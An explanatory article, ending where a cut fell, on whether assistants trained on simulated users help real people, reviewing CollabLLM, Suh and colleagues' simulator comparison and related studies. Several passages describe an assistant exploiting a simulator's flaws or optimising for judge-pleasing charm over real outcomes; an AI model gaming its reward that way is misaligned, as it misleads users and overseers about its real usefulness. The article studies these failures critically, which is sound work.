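# Do assistants trained on simulated users help real people?

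## How is an assistant trained on simulated users, and what would show that it helps real ones?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have mostly trained them to give good single answers. Some developers now also train assistants to handle whole conversations better, and especially to find out what a person wants but has not said. They do this by letting the assistant practise with a user simulator, a program that writes the user's side of the conversation and is usually a second language model. The assistant has thousands of these practice conversations before real people use it. It is still an open question whether gains measured with simulated users also appear with real people, which is called transfer. They may not, because an assistant can become very good at talking to a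 simulator that only resembles a real user.

### Why developers simulate users

Training on simulated users is older than today's chatbots. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built a simulated customer who wanted cinema tickets, and their reasoning still holds. A program that learns by trial and error needs more trials than one can ask of people. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because they don't show how the customer would have answered a question that nobody asked.

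Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it orders a picture from an image generator. Each update of the model used 256 simulated conversations, and the training run allowed up to 300 updates, or 76,800 conversations. The people who later tried the assistant took a median of about seven minutes per conversation and earned $12 an hour. At that rate, a full run with people instead of simulated users would take about 9,000 hours and cost over $100,000 in wages, and a mistake in the set-up would mean paying for another run.

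Besides money, another obstacle to training with real users is that the method compares 32 attempts at the same request with the same user, and a person who has answered a question once can't come to it fresh another 31 times. A simulator can be reset after each attempt. Using one also means that people don't have to deal with a half-trained assistant.

### One round of training

Training starts from a goal that the assistant cannot see. Pranav M R and colleagues split a detailed description of a photograph into individual details (the car is red, the cat is on the left). They hide between one and fifteen of these, and a language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. The simulator receives the full description, while the assistant receives only the request.

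The assistant then asks the simulator questions one at a time, as many as there are hidden details, and the simulator answers each one. The simulator is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, since otherwise the assistant could do well without learning to ask. At the end, the assistant writes the description for the image generator.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores a conversation or an answer in place of a person, then checks the final text for each hidden detail. The score, or reward *r*, is the share of details it finds, so three out of five gives 0.6.

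The last step changes the assistant's policy, its learned way of choosing what to say next given the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities behind those choices according to the reward, with no model answer to copy. Here the program subtracts the average reward of the 32 attempts from the reward of each one:

*A*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ − (average *r* of the group)

As a small example, suppose four attempts at a request with five hidden details recover one, two, two and three of them. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and subtracting the average of 0.4 gives −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The program then makes the word choices in the best attempt slightly more probable and those in the worst slightly less probable. Subtracting the average also cancels the credit for easy guesses. If the request mentions a beach, every attempt will include sand, so sand gives none of them an advantage.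 The next round uses new requests.

Other developers keep this loop but change its parts. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, draw the hidden goals from real chatbot logs, allow up to five exchanges, and average the marks from 0 to 10 that two LLM judges give the whole conversation. Li and colleagues recorded only whether the conversation ended with the right tickets. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, add together a task score, a penalty for length and a judge's mark for engagement. The choice of reward matters because training moves the assistant towards whatever the reward measures, and charm can raise a judge's mark for a conversation more easily than it can raise a count of recovered details.

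### The user as the learner's environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever turns the learner's action into its next situation. A chess program's environment is the rules and the opponent, and an assistant's is mostly the user. In Suh and colleagues' formal description, *o*ₜ is the conversation up to the user's *t*-th message and *a*ₜ is the assistant's reply. The user's reaction determines P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probabilities of what the assistant faces next. Changing the user therefore changes the environment, even if every task and scoring rule stays the same.

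A predictable simulator exposes the assistant to only a narrow range of user behavior. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience, while a language model playing a user tends to do none of this. For example, a simulated customer who wants to return a purchase often opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one may give a first name and wait. An assistant trained only on the simulated opening has never needed to ask for an order number and has not learned what to do when the customer cannot find one.

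Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulator. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report 82 to 84% when newer models play the user, and 63.6% with people. They report the same human figure as Zhou and colleagues despite naming a newer agent, so they may have reused it. If they did, part of the wider gap comes from the change of agent.

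Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users overstated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. All these comparisons used agents that had already been trained, so they show how much simulated users differ from real ones, but not how training on simulated users affects an assistant.

Li and colleagues also warned in 2016 that a learner can find and exploit the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated customer wrongly accepts the tickets whenever the assistant uses a certain phrase, training will reinforce the phrase and the success rate will climb. A cross-simulator test, which tries the assistant on a simulator it did not train with, catches some of this. Phan and colleagues tested their assistant on nine unfamiliar simulators, and with all nine it beat an assistant trained with an ordinary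 language model playing the user. The test involved no people, though, and all nine simulators could share the same flaw.

Most studies use a role-played simulator, a language model prompted to act as a user, which needs no human data. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on real users' messages to predict what a user would type next. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between the two in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. When role-playing a user, GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed about 80% of the points in its assigned goal, but only 10% of its conversations passed as human on at least one of three detectors. An earlier fine-tuned simulator passed 41% of the time but conveyed only 61% of the points. The team fine-tuned their own simulator, then rewarded it for both conveying the points and sounding human. It produced usable conversations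 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. Only a test on people can show whether these differences matter to those who use the resulting assistant.

### From reward to welfare

An assistant can succeed in several senses, ordered roughly from the training score to what a person finally cares about. The first is reward in simulation, which shows that the assistant has learned to handle the simulated user. The next is satisfaction, which people report through preferences or ratings. Suh and colleagues asked people at every turn of the conversation which of two assistants they preferred. Wu and colleagues collected ratings out of ten.

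Task outcome is the quality of the finished result, measured by something other than the user's opinion, such as how closely a generated picture resembles the photograph the person was trying to describe. Decision quality is how often people choose correctly, or in line with their own aims, after receiving advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for shopping decisions. Participants scored 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if their purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

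The last outcome is later welfare, meaning whether the person is better off weeks or months afterwards. The closest measure in these studies is a second rating that Liang and colleagues collected after telling buyers whether the product met their needs.

Even measures that sound alike can give different results. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an automatic check marked each task as done or not done. The people involved considered 70.6% of the conversations marked not done to be successful, and a third of those marked done to be failures or only partial successes.

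An invented example shows how an assistant can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Maya must choose between two rental contracts for similar flats. Contract A costs €950 a month for a year, with a fee of two months' rent for leaving early. Contract B costs €1,020 a month and lets her leave at any time. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her employer will move her to another city after six months. If she stays the year, A saves her €840. If she leaves after six months, A costs her €1,480 more. With a 50% chance of moving, B is €320 cheaper on average, and it stays cheaper on average as long as that chance is above about 36%.

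The base assistant, which hasn't been trained on simulated users, lists the clauses in a dull table and asks Maya no questions. It gets seven of the ten clauses right, including the exit fee. The trained assistant asks about her budget, her commute and the light in the kitchen, remembers her answers, and explains every clause correctly except the exit fee. Suppose 100 tenants in Maya's position use each assistant, and half of them have to move.

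| Measure | Base assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in simulation (share of a simulated tenant's wishes drawn out) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Preference (tenants who pick it in a side-by-side trial) | 35% | 65% |
| Satisfaction (average rating out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Task outcome (clauses explained correctly, out of 10) | 7 | 9 |
| Decision quality (tenants who choose contract B) | 70% | 45% |
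| Later welfare (average rent and fees) | €9,276 | €9,356 |

The bottom of the table also suggests why studies rarely measure outcomes. By the usual statistical standards, about 60 tenants per assistant would be enough to detect the difference in choices. The resulting €80 difference is small compared with the thousands of euros that separate tenants who moved from tenants who stayed, so detecting it would take roughly 17,000 tenants per assistant. A single outcome shows very little about whether a decision was good. If Maya signs contract A and the transfer never comes, she ends up €840 richer even though she decided poorly.

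Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. Real participants rated the two almost equally right after using them, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But the assistant trained on immediate ratings got −0.16 on the decision score, while the other got 0.43.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why a pleasant exchange might do harm. In an experiment with 180 people, participants who first answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, checked less and accepted more faulty answers. One task was a flat hunt in which the advice could break one of the tenant's stated conditions. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, so the experiment tested the effect of asking questions and did not test training on simulated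 users.

### What a fair test needs

To show that the training caused a benefit, a test has to rule out other explanations. It should compare the trained assistant with the same base assistant without that training, and give both the same instructions. If the base models or prompts also differed, researchers couldn't tell what caused any difference in results. They should randomly assign which assistant each person uses, or the order in which each person uses both, because people who seek out a new assistant probably differ from those who don't. Participants should also not know which assistant they are using, since a label such as "improved" could raise ratings by itself.

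Giving participants a real stake is harder. Someone who is only pretending to rent a flat has little reason to read the lease closely. Two studies used partial remedies, though neither gave participants nearly as much at stake as signing their own contract would. Suh and colleagues let participants pick a writing topic they knew, and Pranav M R and colleagues offered a $2 bonus for good performance, which they ended up paying to everyone.

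The outcome should also be something other than the training reward, because hundreds of updates push the policy towards whatever raises that reward, even if it helps nobody. Having real people talk to the assistant does not solve this if the same LLM judge still scores the conversations. Zhou and colleagues found that such a judge gave the agent higher ratings than people did for how human it seemed and whether they would use it again.

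Few studies come close to doing all of this. Pranav M R and colleagues measured the finished result with 76 people, while Suh and colleagues recorded only the preferences of 283. Wu and colleagues relied on ratings from 201 people and the time they took. Liang and colleagues scored the decisions of 200 people but left out the base assistant.

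## Did people write better with an assistant trained on simulated conversations?

Wu and colleagues used simulated users to train CollabLLM, an assistant for writing, coding and mathematics, and then tested it with people who had a document to write. People who wrote with CollabLLM spent less time and rated their documents and conversations more highly than people who wrote with the untrained model. But only the writers judged the documents, so it is still unknown whether the writing was any better.

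### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

Rating replies one at a time favours an immediate answer over a question, since a question gives the user nothing to work with yet. Wu and colleagues give the example of a simulated user who wants a short program to split a text file into words. The base assistant wrote one at once and assumed the user wanted everything in lower case, without punctuation or common words. The simulated user later corrected these assumptions, but the final program was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its final program passed every test. But an LLM judge that rated only the two opening replies found the base assistant's more helpful.

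CollabLLM's training therefore scores the whole conversation that a reply leads to. Wu and colleagues call the expected score the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[ *R*(*h* + *m* + *f* | *g*) ]

Here *h* is the conversation up to the user's latest message, *m* is the assistant's reply, *g* is the user's goal, and *f* is the rest of the conversation. *R* is the score of the whole conversation. E is the average over all the ways the conversation might continue, weighted by how likely each is.

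No computer can run through every possible continuation, so the training program tries a few. The assistant and a user simulator carry on for up to two more turns, and they do this three times from the same reply. The program then averages the three scores, each of which has this form:

*R* = *S* − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + *J*

*S* is the task score. For code, it depends on whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics, on whether the final answer is right. For documents, it is BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the finished text shares with a target article.

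The middle term is a penalty for length, capped at 1. *λ* is the penalty per token (a word or piece of a word). In the document task *λ* was 0.0001, so 1,000 tokens incurred a penalty of 0.1. *J* is an LLM judge's score between 0 and 1 for interactivity, which covers how engaging the assistant is and how well it finds out what the user needs.

GPT-4o-mini played the user in these continuations. Its prompt included the target article, with instructions not to copy from it. It was also instructed to make vague requests at first, occasionally misspell a word, mention personal preferences, and provide any detail the assistant asked for. Asking questions therefore barely lowers the assistant's score. A 50-token question takes off 0.005, plus a little for the answer, and the formula has no term for a user's irritation at having to answer.

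### Two replies compared

Suppose a user asks for help with a blog post about moving to a small town. Reply A is a complete draft. Reply B asks who will read the post and whether the move turned out well. The program plays three continuations from each reply, with these invented results:

| Continuation | Task score | Length penalty | Judge's mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 1 | 0.30 | −0.26 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
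| Draft, 2 | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Draft, 3 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Question, 1 | 0.38 | −0.19 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Question, 2 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| Question, 3 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

In the last continuation, the simulated user answers "not sure", and the question achieves little. But the question's average score is 0.94 and the draft's is 0.46, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask the question. Of the 0.48 difference, only 0.03 comes from the better document, 0.05 from the shorter conversation, and 0.40 from the judge's score.

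CollabLLM's actual results suggest a similar split. If the document, length and interactivity scores all entered the formula as written, they would add about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.46 respectively to its advantage over the base assistant in the simulated document test. The judge may have mattered less during training. The average reward in the document training data was only 0.31 for preferred replies and 0.25 for rejected ones, so the judge probably gave few high marks.

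Wu and colleagues produced that data by having GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one they were training, write several candidate replies at each turn. The program ranked the candidates by their multiturn-aware reward, labelled a high-ranking one "chosen" and a lower one "rejected", and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. Each of the three tasks supplied 500 training examples, totalling 2,300 to 2,630 turns per task.

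The assistant trained on these conversations was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. One version learned to imitate the chosen replies. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones. In a third version, called online DPO, the assistant went on to generate its own replies, which the program scored in new simulated conversations. A fourth version used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

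### What improved with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared these versions with the base assistant, which had no such training, and with that same assistant given a long prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions, offer suggestions and be concise. The table shows the results for online DPO.

| Task and measure | Base assistant | Prompted assistant | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
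| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

In the published abstract, Wu and colleagues report average gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. These figures average relative improvements, mostly over the prompted assistant. In documents, for example, going from 35.0 to 36.8 counts as a gain of 5.1%. In mathematics, four more correct answers per hundred count as a gain of 32% because the starting point was so low. On the 200 problems they sampled, that would be 33 correct answers instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interactivity average uses the prompted assistant for comparison except in mathematics, where it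 uses the base assistant. With the prompted assistant throughout, the average gain would be about 44%.

The interactivity scores rose much more than the task scores, but they are less informative. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave these scores and was told to give the top mark only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. Training had also rewarded interactivity, so the rise from 46 to 92 mainly shows that CollabLLM learned to do what its reward favoured, and doesn't show that the documents improved as much. In the document task, the PPO version scored lower than online DPO on interactivity, at 78, but its documents were closer to the target articles, with a BLEU score of 38.5. PPO also had the lower interactivity score and the higher task score in coding, but online DPO scored higher on both in mathematics.

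The document scores measure how many phrases a document shares with the target article, so a good essay on the same subject could score badly if it used different wording. CollabLLM was also tested with the same kind of simulated user it was trained with, one that had the target article in its prompt.

Another experiment suggests that simulating later turns of the conversation did little to improve the documents. Wu and colleagues trained some versions with rewards based only on the immediate reply, and others with rewards that also covered the next one, two or three turns. Including later turns gave better results, but every version had a BLEU score between 36 and 38, compared with 32.2 for the base assistant. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else in the training. One possible source is GPT-4o, because CollabLLM had learned from its replies and may have picked up some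 of its way of writing.

CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions carried over to a different kind of task. Wu and colleagues gave the version they had trained on coding a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, while the base assistant did so on 16%. But it also asked more often when there was no need, answering 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the base assistant.

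### The test with 201 writers

For the test on people, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each participant to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and wrote notes on at least six questions about it. Someone who picked a futuristic detective story, for instance, had to think about who the detective was and which crime needed solving.

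Participants then wrote the document with CollabLLM, the base assistant or the prompted assistant. The assistant was again chosen at random, and participants didn't know which one they had. The conversation had to last at least eight exchanges, and the finished text was ideally 200 to 500 words. Participants rated the interaction every three exchanges, then rated the document and the whole interaction at the end, all on a scale of 1 to 10. They earned $10 per conversation, and conversations took 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

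Even with random assignment, several features of the set-up probably favoured an assistant that asks questions. The instructions told participants to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Participants also had notes to answer from, whereas someone who opens a chatbot with only a rough idea may have no answers ready. And they were not supposed to paste in all their notes at once, although doing so would have made many questions unnecessary.

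An assistant that writes a good draft straight away can normally save its user a long conversation, but here users had to continue for at least eight exchanges. This may also partly explain why ratings of the base assistant fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the two assistants that asked questions rose.

CollabLLM's users rated their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average, and 91.4% gave at least 8, compared with 88.5% of the base assistant's users. The difference was larger for scores of 9 or 10, which 56.9% of CollabLLM's users gave, compared with 39.3% of the base assistant's. Also, 63.8% of CollabLLM's users found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the base assistant.

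Users' comments on CollabLLM were mixed. One praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another, quoted by Wu and colleagues on the project's website, had expected a quick summary but got questions, and felt that the result needed less editing to make it personal. Wu and colleagues also report that some users found CollabLLM bland or said they had to put in extra effort to personalise the text. One complained that it knew too little about a recent sporting event and asked for information the user had already given.

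That last complaint fits the way CollabLLM was trained. The simulator was instructed to supply details when asked, and the only penalty for repeating a question was for a few extra tokens, unless the judge marked it down. Having to explain something twice may well bother a real person more than that small penalty reflects.

Users also criticized the other two assistants. A user of the base assistant complained that it agreed with nearly everything and never discussed anything, and a user of the prompted assistant said it kept asking the same questions. Wu and colleagues collected 180 strengths and 180 weaknesses across the three assistants but printed only a selection, so the paper doesn't show how common each complaint was.

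### Where the 17.6% comes from

In the abstract, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. They don't explain how they calculated the first figure, but it appears to be a difference in percentage points. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people gave their own document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% with the base assistant, a difference of exactly 17.6 points.

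Average satisfaction did not rise by 17.6%, though the figure could easily be read that way. In a July 2025 Microsoft blog post, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM's average rating was higher than that of the better of the other two assistants by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, on the same ten-point scales. The share of people above a cut-off can change a lot while the average barely changes. If 18 in every 100 writers gave a 9 instead of an 8, the share giving at least 9 would rise by 18 percentage points, but the average would rise by only 0.18 points.

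Wu and colleagues don't discuss confidence intervals or significance tests for these results, but we can estimate rough intervals because all the percentages above fit groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the base assistant. In groups of that size, 33 people using CollabLLM and 24 using the base assistant would have rated their documents 9 or 10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 0 to 35 percentage points, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. For engagement, the interval is about 4 to 39 points, so the evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they thought more highly of their documents.

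CollabLLM's users took 129 seconds less than users of the base assistant, the faster of the two comparison assistants. If that is a 10.4% saving, CollabLLM's users spent about 18 and a half minutes and the base assistant's users nearly 21. Users of the prompted assistant took the longest, at around 22 minutes.

Two minutes is a useful saving on a short document. But everyone had to complete eight exchanges, so it mostly shows that people got through the required conversation faster, perhaps because they had less to read. It doesn't show how soon they would have stopped if they had been free to. We also can't tell how much of the saving was due to chance, because Wu and colleagues don't report how much the times varied from person to person.

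### What the prompted assistant rules out

The comparison with the prompted assistant tests whether CollabLLM's training was necessary or whether telling a chatbot to ask more questions would have been enough. The prompt asked for much of what CollabLLM had learned to do: clarify vague requests, follow up on specifics and avoid repetition. But people took longer with the prompted assistant than with the base assistant, which Wu and colleagues attributed to unnecessary questions. People spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted assistant, so this prompt, at least, was no substitute for training in terms of speed.

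The evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Ratings of the prompted assistant also rose as conversations went on, though CollabLLM's stayed higher throughout. A prompt alone may therefore provide part of the benefit. CollabLLM's lead of 0.12 points for documents is so small that, without a confidence interval, it doesn't show that training beat the prompt.

CollabLLM and the base assistant may also have had different instructions. Wu and colleagues' appendix contains a general prompt, apparently for CollabLLM, with instructions to be proactive much like those given to the prompted assistant. If CollabLLM had this prompt while people were using it and the base assistant did not, the 17.6-point difference reflects instructions as well as training. The prompted assistant would then be the fairer comparison, but Wu and colleagues don't report what share of its users rated their documents 9 or 10.

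The comparison with the prompted assistant also doesn't rule out that CollabLLM benefited from learning from GPT-4o's replies. Testing that would require a fourth assistant, trained on ordinary GPT-4o replies without simulated users. If people liked it as much as CollabLLM, practice with simulated users could not explain why they liked CollabLLM. Suh and colleagues later followed the same protocol and found no measurable benefit from training with a role-played simulator, which gives some reason to doubt that the practice helped.

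### What independent readers could have added

Wu and colleagues say that CollabLLM led to higher document quality, but they collected the writers' opinions of that quality. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an article about how to test chatbots, more accurately calls the result "perceived quality". It is a measure of satisfaction rather than a task outcome.

The writer's opinion matters to some extent. Only the person who wrote a personal statement knows whether it says what they meant, and when someone writes a story for pleasure, their enjoyment may matter most. However, participants rated the document right after a long conversation with the assistant that had helped to write it. Someone who enjoyed being asked about their detective may rate the story more highly. They may also value the text more because they recognise their own answers in it, even if a stranger would find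 it dull. Zheng and colleagues found that people check answers less carefully after clarifying questions, which is another reason not to rely on the writer's opinion alone.

Independent readers would have had no such attachment. Several of them could have scored each document, or chosen the better of two documents of the same kind, without knowing which assistant had helped write them. Personal statements might have gone to people who select applicants, and blog posts could have been judged partly by how many readers reached the end. Such a test could also have revealed harm that writers tend to miss, for example if CollabLLM's documents were pleasant but rather alike.

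Readers can't know what a writer had in mind, but every participant in this study had answered at least six questions about the planned document before talking to the assistant. A reader could have counted how many ideas from those notes appeared in the finished text, much as Pranav M R and colleagues' judge counted hidden details. A missing idea would not always be a failure, since participants were free to change their minds. Still, the count would have tested CollabLLM's main promise, which is to draw out what people want and put it into the result.

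Participants agreed to let Wu and colleagues share their contributions publicly, and the researchers planned to release the conversations after checking them for personal information. With the notes and final texts from that collection, other researchers could still have the documents read blind without running a new experiment.

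## Does the kind of simulated user decide whether people benefit?

CollabLLM differed from the base assistant in several ways, so we can't tell from its results how much the simulated user contributed. Suh and colleagues tested this by changing only the simulator. People preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator over the base assistant, by 58% to 42%. An assistant trained with a role-played simulator did no better than the base assistant. The experiment measured which replies people liked, but didn't include scores for the texts people wrote.

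### Four simulators and one assistant

Suh and colleagues built all four simulators from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. They took the users' goals from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model summarised what each user had wanted, and the simulator used this summary as its hidden goal.

Three of the simulators were role-played. The basic one wrote every user message itself, following a prompt adapted from Wu and colleagues' prompt for CollabLLM's simulated user. The second began each conversation with a message that a real WildChat user had typed, and role-played only the later messages. The third did the same but also drew a persona at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess" or a careless typist who misspells about one word in five.

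The fine-tuned simulator also started from real openings, but it had learned how users continue a conversation by training on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. One WildChat user, for example, asked for a website as a PDF, received a list of steps, and replied "Can you do that for me?" The simulator also learned when users leave, because the training data marked where each conversation ended.

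The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Two LLM judges scored its conversations for helpfulness, which their instructions defined as fit with the user's goal, usefulness and clarity. Training compared five attempts at each request, all with the same persona, so that an attempt wouldn't score lower just because it was paired with the impatient user. Each training run took about three days on eight graphics processors and used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

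### What 283 people preferred

For the test on people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The writing tasks and the preparation followed the CollabLLM study, but participants had to send at least five messages instead of eight. Two anonymous assistants replied to each message side by side, in random positions, and the participant picked the better reply and explained why.

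Each participant compared two of three assistants: the base assistant, the one trained with the basic role-played simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair, giving at least 450 choices for each.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play training against base | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
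| Fine-tuned-simulator training against base | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator training against role-play training | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

The win rate is the share of choices an assistant won, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won about 58 of every 100 choices, and the base assistant won about 42. Two equally good assistants would each win about 50, so training produced a modest gain of about eight choices per hundred, or somewhere between four and twelve given the interval.

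The interval for role-play training runs from a loss of three or four choices per hundred to a gain of about five, so the result doesn't prove that the training was useless. The study shows fairly clearly that the fine-tuned simulator led to a better-liked assistant than role-play training did, because participants compared the two trained assistants directly.

In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to what they had said earlier, although some found its writing too long or too literary. They praised the role-play-trained assistant for complete, tidy drafts, but often called it stiff and said it used too many bullet points. Some liked the base assistant's brevity, which suited short posts, while others noticed that it lost track of earlier details.

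An important drawback of the side-by-side format is that no participant had a whole conversation with one assistant. After each choice, the conversation continued from the chosen reply, and both assistants answered the next message. If one assistant asked a good question and the participant chose it, the other assistant could use the answer too. The participant could also reject a bad reply before it did any harm. Both effects would tend to hide differences that matter in ordinary use, where an assistant's earlier mistakes stay in the conversation.

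Suh and colleagues did not score the final documents, and the format would also have made such scores hard to interpret. Most participants' texts would have drawn on replies from both assistants, so a good text would not be evidence for either one. The 58% therefore measures satisfaction with single replies, and measuring task outcomes would require a separate experiment.

The human test included only the basic form of role-play training, in which the simulator invented its opening messages. The fine-tuned simulator took its openings from real users, so the test varied both the simulator and the source of the openings. The 57.3% win rate could partly reflect the real openings. A benchmark test of all four trained assistants helps to separate these effects.

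### Which parts of the simulator mattered?

That benchmark, WildBench, has 1,024 real conversations, which Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant receives each conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Three LLM judges, different from those used in training, then check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against base on WildBench | Win rate against base with people |
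|---|---|---|---|
| None (base assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more requirements than the one trained with basic role-play. Using real opening messages accounted for 3.0 of those points, and replacing the later role-played messages with messages from the fine-tuned simulator accounted for the other 4.9. If the same held for people, anyone with a collection of real first messages could get more than a third of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage without fine-tuning a simulator. Personas added another 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

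The benefit depended heavily on the kind of task. Compared with basic role-play, training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics or coding. They also grouped the requirements by what each one tested. The assistant improved most over the base assistant in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail, and clarity. It showed no significant change in numerical accuracy, correct code, or keeping to a required length and format. Training with simulated users seems to have changed how the assistant responded to people far more than its ability to solve problems.

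This also limits what we can conclude from the human study. All 283 participants did writing tasks, where some of the largest gains on WildBench occur. A similar study of people who wanted help with a spreadsheet formula might well have found no gain.

A more capable language model does not necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues repeated the persona role-play with two newer models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with these met 57.5% and 59.2% of requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original, and neither difference was significant. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, though the difference between the first two could be due to chance. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable model playing a persona writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger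 fine-tuned model learns real users' behaviour more accurately. No people tried the assistants trained with these larger simulators.

### Did tests on other simulators predict what people liked?

Cross-simulator tests would be especially useful if they could predict what people like. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator, including a new one that none of the assistants had trained with. The new simulator was fine-tuned on a later set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

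| Simulator used in the test | Base assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
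| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the highest average in every row, even when tested with the role-played simulators used to train the other assistants. The four trained assistants scored almost the same with the basic role-played simulator, but almost ten points apart with the new fine-tuned one. A developer who tested only with the basic simulator would conclude that the choice of simulator for training hardly matters.

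Suh and colleagues conclude that a cross-simulator test can be a practical substitute for testing an assistant with people. The test ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it greatly overestimated the benefit of role-play training. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 20 points more than the base assistant with the simulator it trained with, and nearly 12 points more with the new fine-tuned simulator, but it had no advantage with people.

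One possible reason is that the two language models that judged these conversations had also supplied the reward in training. An assistant that had learned to produce responses they score highly would do well with any simulator. On WildBench, which used different judges, role-play training still had an advantage, but a much smaller one. A cross-simulator test with unchanged judges can show that an assistant has adapted too closely to one simulated user, but not that it has adapted too closely to the judges.

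### Would real conversations have been enough?

The fine-tuned simulator depends on a large collection of real conversations, so the simulator itself might be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant directly on fixed WildChat conversations. It read a real conversation up to some user message and wrote the next reply, which the same judges graded. Training then moved to another fixed example, so the assistant never had to continue the conversation from its own reply.

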